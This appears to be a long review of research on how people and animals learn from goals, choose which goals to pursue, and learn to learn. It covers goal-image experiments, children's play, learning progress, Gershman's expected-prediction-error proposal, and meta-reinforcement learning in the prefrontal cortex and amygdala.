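In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, Molinaro and Collins investigated why people learn less well from goal images. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, such as vegetables or famous monuments. Each trial in a goal block began with two fractals labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal". The participant then saw one of the six pictures and pressed a key. The right key always produced the goal fractal and the other keys the nongoal fractal, now without labels. In other blocks, the messages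 "+1" and "+0" replaced the fractals.

Participants also pressed a separate key to "collect" each point or goal image. Someone who collected the wrong image had presumably forgotten the goal or failed to recognise it.

In one experiment, 90 people saw a new pair of fractals on every trial. They pressed the right key 80 per cent of the time when learning from points and 67 per cent when learning from goal images, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In another experiment, 93 people had the same goal image throughout. They were right 80 per cent of the time with points and 77 per cent with goal images, and the gap had almost disappeared by the last two times each picture appeared in a block.

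Forgetting the goal explains little of the gap. Even when the goal changed on every trial, participants responded correctly to 95 per cent of outcomes at the collection stage, compared with 98 per cent for points. Participants who had more trouble recognising goals than points did not reliably show the largest drops in learning.

A likelier explanation is that keeping a goal in mind uses up working memory, the small store of information a person can hold and use at any moment, leaving less for remembering which key goes with which picture. This would explain why a single, unchanging goal helped so much. But working memory may not fully explain the gap in learning speed between points and goals, because a small gap remained even when the goal never changed. The size of the gap was also unrelated to people's scores on a separate memory test.

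Goal images may be less rewarding than points. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated getting a goal image at about 3.5 and getting a point at about 3.7. Molinaro and Collins speculate that a weaker reward could be useful, since it would stop people from caring too much about arbitrary goals.

A weaker reward is hard to distinguish from slower learning. In Molinaro and Collins's models, the learner keeps an estimate Q for each key and picture and corrects it by a fraction α of the prediction error. Suppose Q starts at 0, a goal image is worth 0.7 and α is 0.3. The first success raises Q by 0.21. If the image is worth 1 and α is 0.21, the first success raises Q by the same amount. After many successes, Q approaches 0.7 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the right key would have the highest estimate in both, so a participant's choices might look much the same.

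The results are inconclusive. A model with a weaker reward fitted best when the goal image never changed, but a model with separate learning rates for points and goals fitted best when the image changed on every trial. The model with separate learning rates also fitted best in later experiments with other arrangements of goals.

### From a remembered image to a simple rule

In the later experiments, Molinaro and Collins tested a theory of how learning from goals becomes easier with practice. At first, a person holds the goal image in working memory, compares each outcome with it and treats a match as a reward. This works immediately for almost any goal, but it leaves less working memory for learning the task.

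After pursuing several similar goals, the person may notice that the goals share a simple feature. If every goal image is purple, for example, the person needs to remember only the colour, not the whole pattern. Molinaro and Collins call this rule a compressed reward function, because it keeps only the information needed to recognise success. With repeated use, the rule moves into long-term memory and the person can apply it automatically, which frees working memory for the task.

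They compare this to learning chess. A beginner may try to remember particular winning positions, later replace them with a rule such as controlling the centre, and eventually follow the rule without thinking about it.

If working memory holds the goals, learning should get worse as the number of goals rises. Molinaro and Collins tested this with 54 people, using the same kind of task. Each participant did two blocks with points and four blocks with goals, which used one, two, three or four pairs of fractals. Every goal block had six pictures to learn, each shown 12 times.

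Accuracy fell steadily as the number of pairs rose from one to four. With four pairs, participants roughly matched the initial performance of people in the earlier experiment when the goal changed on every trial, and with one pair, that of people who kept the same goal throughout. Even with one pair, participants learned better from points.

Each trial began by showing the only goal that mattered, so participants did not need to remember the others in the block. They were equally good at collecting goal images however many pairs the block contained. The extra goals therefore made the keys harder to learn without making success harder to recognise. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people keep the whole set of goals in mind, perhaps because they are looking for a rule that covers every goal.

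A simpler explanation is that participants in a block with more goals see more images, and see each one less often, so they may just mix them up. The next experiment, with 51 people, held constant the number of images and how often they appeared. It replaced the fractals with eight simple figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, one feature distinguished goals from nongoals; for example, all the filled figures were goals and all the empty ones were nongoals. In others, participants had to consider all three features to tell them apart.

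Participants learned the keys better when a simple rule based on one feature was enough (t = 3.31, p = 0.002). By the second block of each kind, they pressed the right key 71 per cent of the time with the simple rule and 61 per cent without it. No one had told them to look for a rule, and they didn't need one to do the task, because each trial still began by showing the goal.

This is good evidence that the structure of a set of goals affects learning, and that repetition alone cannot explain the effect. It is weaker evidence for the theory's last step, in which the rule moves to long-term memory. A simple rule could also help a person who still holds it in working memory, because "filled" takes up less room there than a list of four figures.

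### What the control experiments exclude

If people get the same goal image repeatedly, it might gradually gain a stored value of its own, without a rule. Molinaro and Collins tested this with another 51 people. For some pictures, the same goal image returned on 75 per cent of trials, and for others on 50 or 25 per cent. The remaining trials used new images.

Repeating images was not enough to raise accuracy, which was 66 per cent for the images that returned most often, 61 per cent for the middle group and 64 per cent for those that returned least. Molinaro and Collins suggest that repetition did not help because each block had too many images for participants to find a rule. They accept that it may help when a person has only a few goals.

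An image's past labels seem to affect how rewarding it is, even when each trial starts by labelling it as the goal or nongoal. Molinaro and Collins tested this with a further group of 51 people, using some images as the goal on half their trials and as the nongoal on the other half. Participants pressed the correct key 55 per cent of the time with these images, compared with 62 per cent for a pair whose labels never changed. The rates should not have differed if only the current label counted.

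The drop was not due to participants seeing the consistent images as goals more often. Accuracy was 61 per cent when they had two consistent pairs and saw each pair half as often. Participants made more mistakes collecting the images with changing labels, so confusion about the current goal may explain some of the drop. But the people who became more confused were not reliably the ones whose learning suffered most.

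These experiments suggest that a label can change a person's reward function immediately by making an image rewarding, but that earlier labels continue to influence how well the person learns from that image. Lasting changes also appeared in the experiment with a single goal image. Participants at first liked the goal and nongoal images about equally, but by the end they rated the goal image 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale.

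### Reaction times and remaining doubts

If a rule lets people judge outcomes automatically, they should collect goals faster and learn better. Molinaro and Collins found that participants tended to learn more in the kinds of block where they collected goals faster. The time participants took to choose a key had little or no relation to how well they learned, so the link was not just due to their being faster at everything in easy blocks.

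They then built a model in which the learning rate depends on how quickly a person collects rewards. Slower collection went with a lower learning rate. This model had fewer parameters than one with a separate learning rate for each condition. It fitted about as well in the experiment with one to four goals, and better in the experiment with simple and complex rules. A version in which collection speed affected random errors in choosing a key fitted worse. This suggests that people had trouble learning from outcomes rather than trouble using what they had learned.

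Molinaro and Collins stress that the link with reaction times is only a correlation. Someone who has already learned the right key expects to see a goal image and can prepare to collect it, so better learning could cause faster collection.

Their account of compression is also incomplete. They have no model of how people work out a rule from one trial to the next or how the rule moves into long-term memory, and they did not record brain activity. All the participants were university students. Across the six experiments, they excluded about a quarter of participants for missing too many trials, failing to collect rewards or showing other signs of inattention, so the results may not apply to people who concentrate less. In every experiment the right key always produced the goal, whereas effort in everyday life often fails to achieve its goal.

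A compressed rule can also leave out something important. Someone who has learned to look for purple will be pleased by a purple image that isn't the goal. Molinaro and Collins suggest testing whether people make systematic errors of this kind. They liken this to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple measure replaces the richer values it stands for, as when a person who wants to be healthy starts to care mainly about a daily step count.

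In the laboratory, the experimenter picked each goal and decided what counted as reaching it. Participants never had to ask whether a goal was worth pursuing, which people must do when they set their own goals.

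## How people choose which goals to pursue

People sometimes set themselves goals that are hard to explain by any reward they already had. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions Gareth Wild, who decided to park in every space of a particular supermarket car park. It is harder to say what made this project worth starting than how Wild could track his progress.

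### Children who take the long way round

Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, asked 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch things, once to help an experimenter and once as a game. In one room, some pencils stood in a cup on a low desk and others hung on the wall, where children could reach the highest only by jumping. In another room, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral path of dots and tape. Each child helped in one room and played in the other.

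When helping, 31 of the 38 children took the easy option. When playing, 25 did something that took more effort, such as following the spiral or going for a pencil on the wall. The difference was largest with the stickers, where none of the 19 children took a detour when helping but 12 of 19 did when playing. With the pencils, 7 of 19 chose the harder option when helping and 13 of 19 when playing, but this difference was not statistically significant by itself.

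All 13 children who chose the wall reached straight up for their pencil, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child walked the spiral five times, at one point putting the stickers back to go round again. Chu and Schulz call this behaviour conditionally rational, because the children took on needless effort and then acted efficiently given that choice.

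The same thing happened when children had to search. A ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or in one of a set of twelve, and a button that played music could be on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Only 9 of 40 four- and five-year-olds started with the larger set when they needed the ball or the music for something, compared with 24 of 40 in play. When the experiment was repeated, 10 of 40 started with the larger set when they needed the item and 30 of 40 did in play. Of the 54 children across both experiments who chose the larger set in play, 36 said that the smaller one would be easier. Three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set in both situations, and many didn't seem to know which was easier.

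These results show that children will give up efficiency on purpose, but not how they come up with games by themselves, because the experimenters supplied the object to fetch, the props and the suggestion to play. Chu and Schulz doubt that a reward for learning explains this inefficiency, because many games use skills that children already have. They suggest that people enjoy making up problems for its own sake, and that the habit leads them to ideas they would not otherwise have had.

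### Choosing what to practise

Other researchers think people choose goals for what they can learn from them. Learning progress is the change in a person's performance on a task over time. A learner who seeks it will avoid tasks that are impossible or already easy, because performance on them doesn't change.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues tested this in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021). Their 382 adult participants each chose 250 times among four families of cartoon monsters. After each choice, the participant saw a monster from that family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the answer depended on a single visible feature, and in the hardest learnable family, it depended on a combination of two. In the fourth family, the answers were random. The researchers told about half the participants to learn as much as they could for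 a test, and let the others do as they liked.

They then modelled how attractive each family was to each person:

attraction = w₁ × recent accuracy + w₂ × learning progress

Recent accuracy was measured over the last 15 guesses about that family, and learning progress was the difference in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those 15. Someone who improves from 50 to 80 per cent makes 30 points of progress, while someone guessing about the random family makes almost none. The model with both terms beat versions with only one for 71 per cent of the people told to learn and 74 per cent of the others.

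Learning progress helps to predict what people choose, but some people were drawn to it and others away from it. On a common scale, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the group left to choose freely and 0.06 in the group told to learn, with a standard deviation above 0.6 in both. The people told to learn spent 37 per cent of their choices on the random family, compared with 23 per cent for those left to choose freely. Participants who followed progress learned more. Among them, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly chose what they were getting wrong.

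Two studies by another group had similar findings. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) found that adults stayed longer with a set of events while they were getting better at predicting it, and that expected progress and novelty influenced what they chose next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found similar preferences in 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game.

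A person can also get closer to a goal without performing any better. Someone trying every combination on a lock fails until the last try, but each failure leaves fewer combinations to test. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this latent learning progress. In their game, 175 students repeatedly chose which of six potions to try to make. Short recipes had two ingredients and 12 possible sequences, while long recipes had four ingredients and 24 possible sequences. After a student has tried nine different wrong sequences for a short recipe, only three of the 12 remain, but the usual measure of learning progress is still zero.

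A model based on past success and latent progress best described about 63 per cent of the students, while one based on past success and ordinary learning progress best described only 12 per cent. On average, students preferred potions they had not yet made but were close to working out. This game was well suited to latent progress because every failure ruled out a recipe for certain. In a task with unreliable feedback, a single failure would rule out much less.

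Not everyone followed this strategy. Eight students kept making the few potions they already knew, and others switched between potions with no obvious plan. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models also differ from one another in how they choose goals, but that none matches the range of human exploration.

### Games as programs that output reward

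People who choose from a menu of potions don't have to invent a goal. Davidson and colleagues studied how people invent goals by asking them to make up single-player games in a virtual version of a child's bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a small program.

A program for a ball-throwing game might add a point each time the player holds a ball, the ball then flies through the air, and it comes to rest in a bin. A second program, the interpreter, runs the game program on a record of what the player did and outputs a score. Each game program is therefore a reward function that can depend on a whole sequence of events. If it checked only whether the ball was in the bin, it would also reward a player for placing the ball there by hand.

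The programs show how people build new goals out of familiar parts. The five most common structures made up almost half of the structures in the games, while 63 of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects. People stacked blocks and threw balls, a few threw blocks, and nobody tried to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It scores each candidate on 89 features, such as whether its parts are related and whether the actions seem possible. The model learned how to weight the features by comparing the human games with scrambled versions of them. An evolutionary search then looked for high-scoring games of many different types. When 100 people rated a selection, their ratings of human games and the model's games of the same types did not differ significantly on seven measures, including fun and creativity.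 The model also produced games of types that no participant had invented. On a five-point scale, raters judged these about 1.4 points less human-like than the human games and 1.0 point less fun to play.

The model's score measures how closely a game resembles the ones people make up, which doesn't explain why someone would choose to play it. Raters judged higher-scoring games to be more fun but less creative. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding a higher-level objective such as curiosity, novelty or learning progress, but leave this to future work.

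### A standard that depends on the agent

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes an objective of this kind. The agent makes decisions at two levels. The upper level picks a goal, which sets the reward for the lower level, and the lower level learns how to reach that goal. In the simplest version, the goal is a single state, with a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else.

Gershman's upper level changes the reward itself, which goes further than breaking a task into stages. A forager who chooses a patch of trees and then picks the fruit seeks the same reward throughout. The paper compares changing the reward to having a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding.

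The upper level needs a standard for comparing goals. In the evolutionary simulations, the standard was fitness, which is external because it scores every agent by the same rule. The standard can be external even when an agent's rewards are elaborate. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a design in which rewards can depend on expectations and comparisons, but the researchers rank those rewards by how often the agent visits food in its lifetime. Gershman wants a standard that depends on the agent's own features, which he calls a subjective function.

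A good subjective function should efficiently lead the agent to a wide range of goals. It should use machinery that a learner already has, and the agent shouldn't be able to score well by deceiving itself. It should also work however the agent divides the world into states, because goals may influence that division. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a walk to the park. All the routes are equivalent to someone who only wants to get there, but not to someone who also wants to pass a favourite café.

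### Expected prediction error

Gershman's candidate is expected prediction error. An ordinary learner tries to accumulate reward. This agent tries to accumulate reward prediction errors instead, which means that it seeks out good surprises:

U = expected sum of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

Here we need to separate the agent's estimate from the truth. Let V̂ be the value the agent expects from a goal, and V the value it would actually get if it pursued the goal as well as possible. Writing out each error gives:

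(r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀) + γ(r₁ + γV̂₂ − V̂₁) + γ²(r₂ + γV̂₃ − V̂₂) + …

Every estimate after V̂₀ appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the rewards and the first estimate remain:

U = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V̂₀ = V − V̂

For example, suppose an agent is two steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The true value at the start is 0.81. If the agent's estimates along the way are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, its errors are 0.15, 0.22 and 0.20. After discounting, they add up to 0.51, which is the true starting value minus the agent's first estimate (0.81 − 0.3).

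The cancellation requires the estimates to stay fixed, or change only slowly, while the agent adds up the errors. Once the agent has chosen a goal, V̂ at the starting point is a constant, so it can increase U only by increasing V. It therefore pursues its goal just as efficiently as an ordinary learner would. This matches what the children did on the spiral, where they chose an odd goal but pursued it sensibly.

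Suppose the agent can choose among a goal it has mastered, one it could learn and one that is impossible. Their true values are 0.95, 0.6 and 0, and the agent's estimates are 0.95, 0.3 and 0. Only the learnable goal has a positive U, of 0.3. Once the agent learns that goal's true value, its estimate reaches 0.6, U falls to zero and the agent is no longer drawn to the goal.

An agent that had learned everything would then have no reason to prefer one goal to another. Gershman therefore also gives a mixed formula, in which a weight α sets how much plain value counts:

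αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − α)V̂

The table shows both scores, with α at 0.2:

| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Learnable, at first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Learnable, once learned | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent starts with the learnable goal and later returns to the mastered one, because that has the higher value. It switches before its estimate is accurate, since the learnable goal's mixed score drops below 0.19 once the estimate passes about 0.51. A smaller α would keep the agent on the learnable goal longer.

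### Hedonic adaptation and the evidence from psychology

Gershman connects losing interest in mastered goals with hedonic adaptation, the tendency for pleasure in good things to fade. In a 1978 study, lottery winners were not generally happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. In a later gambling experiment, recent prediction errors strongly predicted people's reported happiness at that moment. People also tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even if the total is lower, which makes sense if they enjoy improvement as well as money.

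None of these studies examined how people choose goals, and some of the findings have other explanations. Gershman also cites the way a food becomes less appealing when someone eats it repeatedly, but a drive that shrinks as the body's need is met would produce that too.

Gershman interprets the children's behaviour differently from Chu and Schulz. In Gershman's view, jumping or walking along a spiral has a less predictable result than the easy option, so children learn something about their own ability by trying it. If so, the spiral should become less appealing as a child learns how the walk will go. If children instead enjoy inventing problems for its own sake, as Chu and Schulz suggest, the appeal could last longer. The child who went round five times fits Chu and Schulz's view a little better, but one child is not much evidence.

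### Can an agent know its own estimate is too low?

V̂ is supposed to be the agent's best estimate of V. If the agent knew that the learnable goal was worth 0.6, it would have no reason to keep estimating 0.3, so it needs some other sign that the estimate is too low.

An agent could use its past prediction errors to estimate the next one. If the last few attempts at a goal all went better than expected, the next may too. Positive Error Bias, an existing algorithm that Gershman considers the closest to the proposal, estimates the error to expect from each action. But an agent has no past errors for a goal it has never tried, so it would have to generalise from similar goals.

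A related difficulty is that V assumes the best possible policy for each goal. Gershman notes that the agent may not know that policy when it chooses, and suggests substituting another, such as the best policy for its current goal. But this could give a low score to a goal the agent could learn to achieve. If the substitute policy earns only 0.3 on the learnable goal, that goal scores 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, even though the agent could learn to earn 0.6.

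Pessimism also raises the score. If the agent's estimate for the mastered goal fell from 0.95 to 0.2, expected prediction error would rise from 0 to 0.75, and the agent would pick that goal over the one it could learn. Gershman says the standard is hard to game by self-deception. This is clearly true of optimism, since an inflated estimate lowers the score. Unless the agent can keep lowering its expectations, pessimism helps only for a while, because each attempt at the goal brings positive errors that push the estimate back up.

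An agent that picks its own reward could also reward itself for staying where it is. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of 10. An agent that chose goals by value alone would choose this one and never move again. If it chose by expected prediction error instead, the goal's score would fall to zero as the agent's value estimate approached 10. But the agent could still switch between trivial goals, such as standing on one tile and then on the next. If its estimate for every new goal started at zero, it could do this indefinitely and get a positive prediction error each time. To avoid this, it would have to recognise that standing on one tile is much like standing on another.

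The proposal is also hard to test without separately measuring what people expect. Gershman uses it to explain why many people at risk of Huntington's disease underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. Because they are too optimistic, a test would probably bring a bad surprise, which they put off. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons gave up half their food for an option whose coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated this option and so had good surprises to look forward to. The proposal can therefore fit either avoiding or seeking information by assuming that expectations were too high or too low.

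Gershman presents no simulations or new experiments, and says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. No one knows how well it would work with a very large number of possible goals.

### Learning progress as a rival

Learning progress has a practical advantage, because an agent can calculate it from its own record without knowing what a goal is truly worth. It ranks the three goals in the table in much the same way, since performance is flat on the mastered and impossible goals and rises on the learnable one once the agent begins to succeed. We therefore can't tell from the monster experiment which standard people use.

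The standards differ when performance gets worse. Suppose a goal becomes harder and an agent's success rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent. Its learning progress is −30 points, so by that measure it should lose interest. Its expected prediction error is also negative as long as it still expects to do as well as before. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that the agent should explore more in this situation because it has something to relearn. They would count any change in performance, whether better or worse, as a reason to explore.

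In one cited experiment, people's exploratory responses rose from 5 to 40 per cent within three or four trials of a change in the task. However, they had to find new answers because the old ones had stopped working, so they may have explored without finding the change attractive. Gershman objects that an agent drawn to errors of both kinds may spend a lot of time in unpleasant states.

Ignoring the sign also makes cheating easier. An agent could let its success rate drop from 90 to 60 per cent and then bring it back to 90, earning 60 points of "progress" without any overall improvement. If the sign were included, the changes of −30 and +30 would cancel.

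Chartouny and colleagues point out that learning progress has no standard formula. Researchers have measured it by prediction errors, percentage correct, competence and the precision of an internal model, and few studies have compared them on the same task. Many artificial agents use one of these measures to choose their activities, but *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that engineers still supply the signal that defines progress.

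Evolution may have given people a way to choose goals, and some of the circuits involved may be known. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (Koszeghy and Passecker, 2026) proposes that a loop between the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum selects goals and keeps a person engaged with them. It quotes reports from two patients receiving electrical stimulation of the ventral striatum. Within a minute of the current starting, one announced a plan to visit Cologne Cathedral, and went the day after the operation. The other wanted to take up bowling again after 12 years. Two anecdotes can't show how the brain ranks goals or whether prediction errors are involved. Gershman suggests looking for more direct evidence by stimulating dopamine neurons in animals and seeing whether the animals choose different goals.

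## The prefrontal cortex as a system that learns to learn

Animals can learn to adapt to new situations much faster without any change in what they want. Harry Harlow demonstrated this in monkeys in 1949. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a well containing food. The same object hid the food for six trials, while the objects' left and right positions varied at random. Harlow then replaced both objects with new ones. The monkeys were slow to settle on the correct object in the first pairs, but after about 300 pairs they needed only one trial. If they found food under the first object they tried, they stuck with it, and if not, they switched.

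Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, propose how a brain could acquire this ability. They treat the prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the striatum and thalamus it connects to, as a recurrent network. In their account, dopamine drives the outer loop by slowly adjusting the network's connections over many related tasks. The network's activity becomes the inner loop, which learns each new task quickly. This outer loop changes only how the animal learns, unlike the one in Zheng and colleagues' system, which changes the reward itself.

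### Training the network

The simplest version of the theory uses two levers that pay off with different probabilities. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the researchers draw new probabilities for the levers and reset the network's activity.
2. On each trial, the network receives its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. It outputs a probability of choosing each lever and an estimate V of future reward.
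3. A model-free algorithm compares V with the rewards that actually follow. It adjusts the connection weights to make V more accurate and to make actions that went better than expected more likely.
4. The next episode has new probabilities, but the objective is still to collect as much discounted reward as possible.
5. After thousands of episodes, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on new pairs of levers.

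The error in the third step is a version of the reward prediction error that looks several steps ahead:

δ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏV(state k steps later) − V(present state)

The weights change too slowly to record which lever is better in each episode, and that information would be useless in the next episode anyway. But they can store a rule for using recent outcomes, such as "stay after a win". To follow such a rule, the network must track its recent choices and rewards in its activity, which is why it needs the last action and reward as inputs.

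With its weights frozen, the trained network tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this problem. When it had been trained on problems where the two probabilities always added up to 1, it found the better lever sooner, because a loss on one lever was evidence in favour of the other.

In another simulation, the probabilities were stable for a while and then changed often. The network relied more on each new outcome during the period of frequent change, as people do in the same task. Adjusting its weights slowly had produced a network that learned much faster from outcomes. The learning rate that best described its choices was thousands of times larger than the 0.00005 used for those adjustments.

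### Harlow's task and the two-step task

For Harlow's task, Wang and colleagues showed a network two pictures on a simulated screen, and it chose one by turning its gaze. The correct picture gave a reward of 1 and the other −1. As in the original experiment, each pair lasted six trials. After training, the best networks chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even with pictures they had never seen. Their accuracy improved during training much as the monkeys' had.

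Only 14 of the 50 networks reached this level, and the learning curves come from those 14. They also needed far more practice than the monkeys, which already had a lifetime's experience of objects and food. After a network began to beat chance, it typically took nearly 5,000 more episodes to reach its best performance.

The two-step task tests whether a learner uses knowledge of which actions lead to which states. In the version Wang and colleagues simulated, going left leads to state 1 on 80 per cent of trials and to state 2 on the rest, and going right reverses these probabilities. One state gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and these reward probabilities occasionally swap.

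Suppose a learner goes left, happens to reach state 2, and gets a reward. A model-free learner will now be more likely to go left, because going left was followed by a reward. But if state 2 is the better state, going right pays off with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, compared with 0.26 for going left. A model-based learner will therefore tend to switch. The two kinds of learner differ whenever the first choice has an unusual result:

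| Result of the first choice | Outcome | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual state | Reward | Repeat it | Repeat it |
| Unusual state | Reward | Repeat it | Switch |
| Usual state | No reward | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual state | No reward | Switch | Repeat it |

With its weights frozen after 10,000 training episodes, the network showed the same model-based pattern as rats in a similar task. Its prediction errors also closely matched those of a model-based planner (r² = 0.89). A model-free algorithm had trained the network, so model-based behaviour in animals doesn't necessarily require a separate, built-in planning system. The network matched people less closely. It was purely model-based, whereas people in an earlier brain-scanning study showed signs of both model-based and model-free learning.

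### Blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex

If the theory is right, an animal should need changes in its prefrontal connections while it is learning how to learn, but not when it later uses that ability. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this in mice that licked one of two spouts for water. One spout was more likely to give water, and the probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many daily sessions, the mice learned to favour the spout that had given water more often on recent trials.

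The researchers used a light-activated protein to block CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen their connections. The protein prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact. In a separate experiment, they briefly silenced the orbitofrontal cortex itself:

| Intervention | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking plasticity after every choice during 30 training sessions | 5, plus 5 controls | Mice were slower to learn to use recent rewards |
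| Blocking plasticity in alternate sessions after training | 5 | No detectable change |
| Silencing the area before about 13 per cent of choices after training | 6, plus 5 controls | Recent rewards had little influence on those choices |

The first two results fit the theory well. During the first five sessions, the mice with blocked plasticity performed about as well as the controls, and the difference emerged later. The third result shows that trained mice still needed the area's activity even though they no longer needed this kind of plasticity there. When the researchers silenced the area, the mice tended to fall back on a preference for one side.

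The groups were small, and learning was delayed rather than prevented. The protein also leaves other kinds of plasticity intact, including some short-lived changes that could help a mouse from one trial to the next. Recent rewards influenced choices again soon after the silencing ended. If the orbitofrontal cortex had held the only record of those rewards, silencing it should have erased the record, so other areas probably help to store it. Hattori and colleagues also expect other regions to help maintain values.

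They also recorded neurons in seven mice throughout training. As the mice learned to use recent rewards, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex more strongly encoded the value of the last choice and the combined value of both spouts. Their representation of values also became more stable from one session to the next. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) reports related changes in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats as they learned how food sources ran out and refilled. Changes in the neurons' activity came to reflect this rule and altered how the network learned values from rewards.

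Unlike the mice, the artificial networks that Hattori and colleagues trained learned to alternate between the spouts. Alternating helped because once water was ready at a spout, it stayed available until that spout was chosen, so a spout became more likely to have water the longer it went unchosen.

### Fast learning in the amygdala

*Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning* (Lee, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning which cues predict good or bad outcomes. Mice smelled one of two odours and then received either water or nothing. In the stable task, the same odour always predicted water, while in the reversal task the odours swapped roles halfway through every session. The researchers used licking before the water arrived to measure how much the mouse valued each odour.

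Mice that had experienced many reversals learned much faster. The time constant of learning, roughly the number of trials needed to complete two-thirds of the change, fell from 80.5 to 2.4 trials for an odour that began to predict water, and from 52.3 to 8.1 for one that stopped predicting it.

But mice trained on reversals also forgot more quickly. After the stable task, mice still distinguished the odours eight days later. After reversal training, they licked to both odours at the start of the next day's session, although the odours had not swapped overnight. A five-minute pause during a session had a similar effect. This would make sense if the mice had stored the current rule in ongoing activity, which fades more easily than a change in the connections between neurons.

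To test this, Lee and colleagues injected the amygdala with a drug that blocks CaMKII. On the first day of the stable task, eight mice given the drug distinguished the odours less well than 11 given salt water. The drug had no effect on seven mice that had mastered the reversal task. In another five mice, silencing the amygdala while the odour was present impaired performance on both tasks. Silencing it just before the odour appeared impaired performance only on the reversal task. In that task, amygdala neurons also carried information between trials about which odour rule was in force.

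Wang and colleagues had thought this kind of learning might depend on particular circuits through the prefrontal cortex. The new results suggest that the amygdala is also involved, although it may receive information about the current rule from the orbitofrontal cortex or another region.

Lee and colleagues also addressed a weakness in the original simulations, which froze the networks' weights even though connections in a living brain never stop changing. They built networks whose weights changed at every step. These networks at first learned reversals slowly, by changing their weights, and then abruptly became much faster. After that, they could handle reversals even when the researchers turned off weight changes.

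This only worked when the training algorithm, backpropagation through time, could trace the effects of earlier events over a long enough period. Networks did not develop fast learning when it could trace back only about a dozen trials. The algorithm works backwards through a record of the network's past activity. Hattori and colleagues used a similar method and acknowledge that it isn't biologically realistic. It is still unclear how real synapses could achieve the same result.

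### How a reversal can look like a new reward

When a mouse suddenly starts licking to an odour it used to ignore, it may only have worked out that the odours have swapped roles, though its reward function may seem to have changed. Researchers call the current rule a hidden state because the mouse cannot observe it directly and has to infer it from outcomes.

Suppose that one odour is followed by water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and that the mouse knows these numbers. Let p be its estimate of the probability that A is the better odour. If a drop of water is worth 1, and we ignore any rewards after the current trial, the values are:

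V(A) = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)

V(B) = 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)

The mouse starts out 90 per cent sure that A is better, but then smells A twice and gets no water. A miss is four times as likely if A is the worse odour, so each miss divides the odds that A is better by four. The odds fall from 9 to 2.25 and then to about 0.56. If we ignore the small chance of a reversal between these trials, the values change as follows:

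| | Probability that A is better | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the misses | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| After one miss | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| After two misses | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

B's value has more than doubled, though the mouse has not smelled B during this time. A learner with a separate cached value for each odour would have lowered A's value but left B's at 0.26. Water is worth 1 and no water is worth 0 in every row of the table, so the reward function has stayed the same. The mouse has only changed its estimate of which odour predicts water.

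Lee and colleagues observed this kind of inference in six mice. After a reversal, they presented only one odour for up to 20 trials and then brought back the other. The mice's licking and dopamine responses to the second odour had already changed. During their first reversal, mice showed no such inference in their licking.

The direction of the change depended on what the mice had learned about the odours. When one odour stopped predicting water, mice trained on odours with opposite outcomes (12 mice) licked more in response to the other odour. Mice trained on odours that always changed together (six mice) licked less in response to it, and mice trained on independent odours (six mice) hardly changed their licking.

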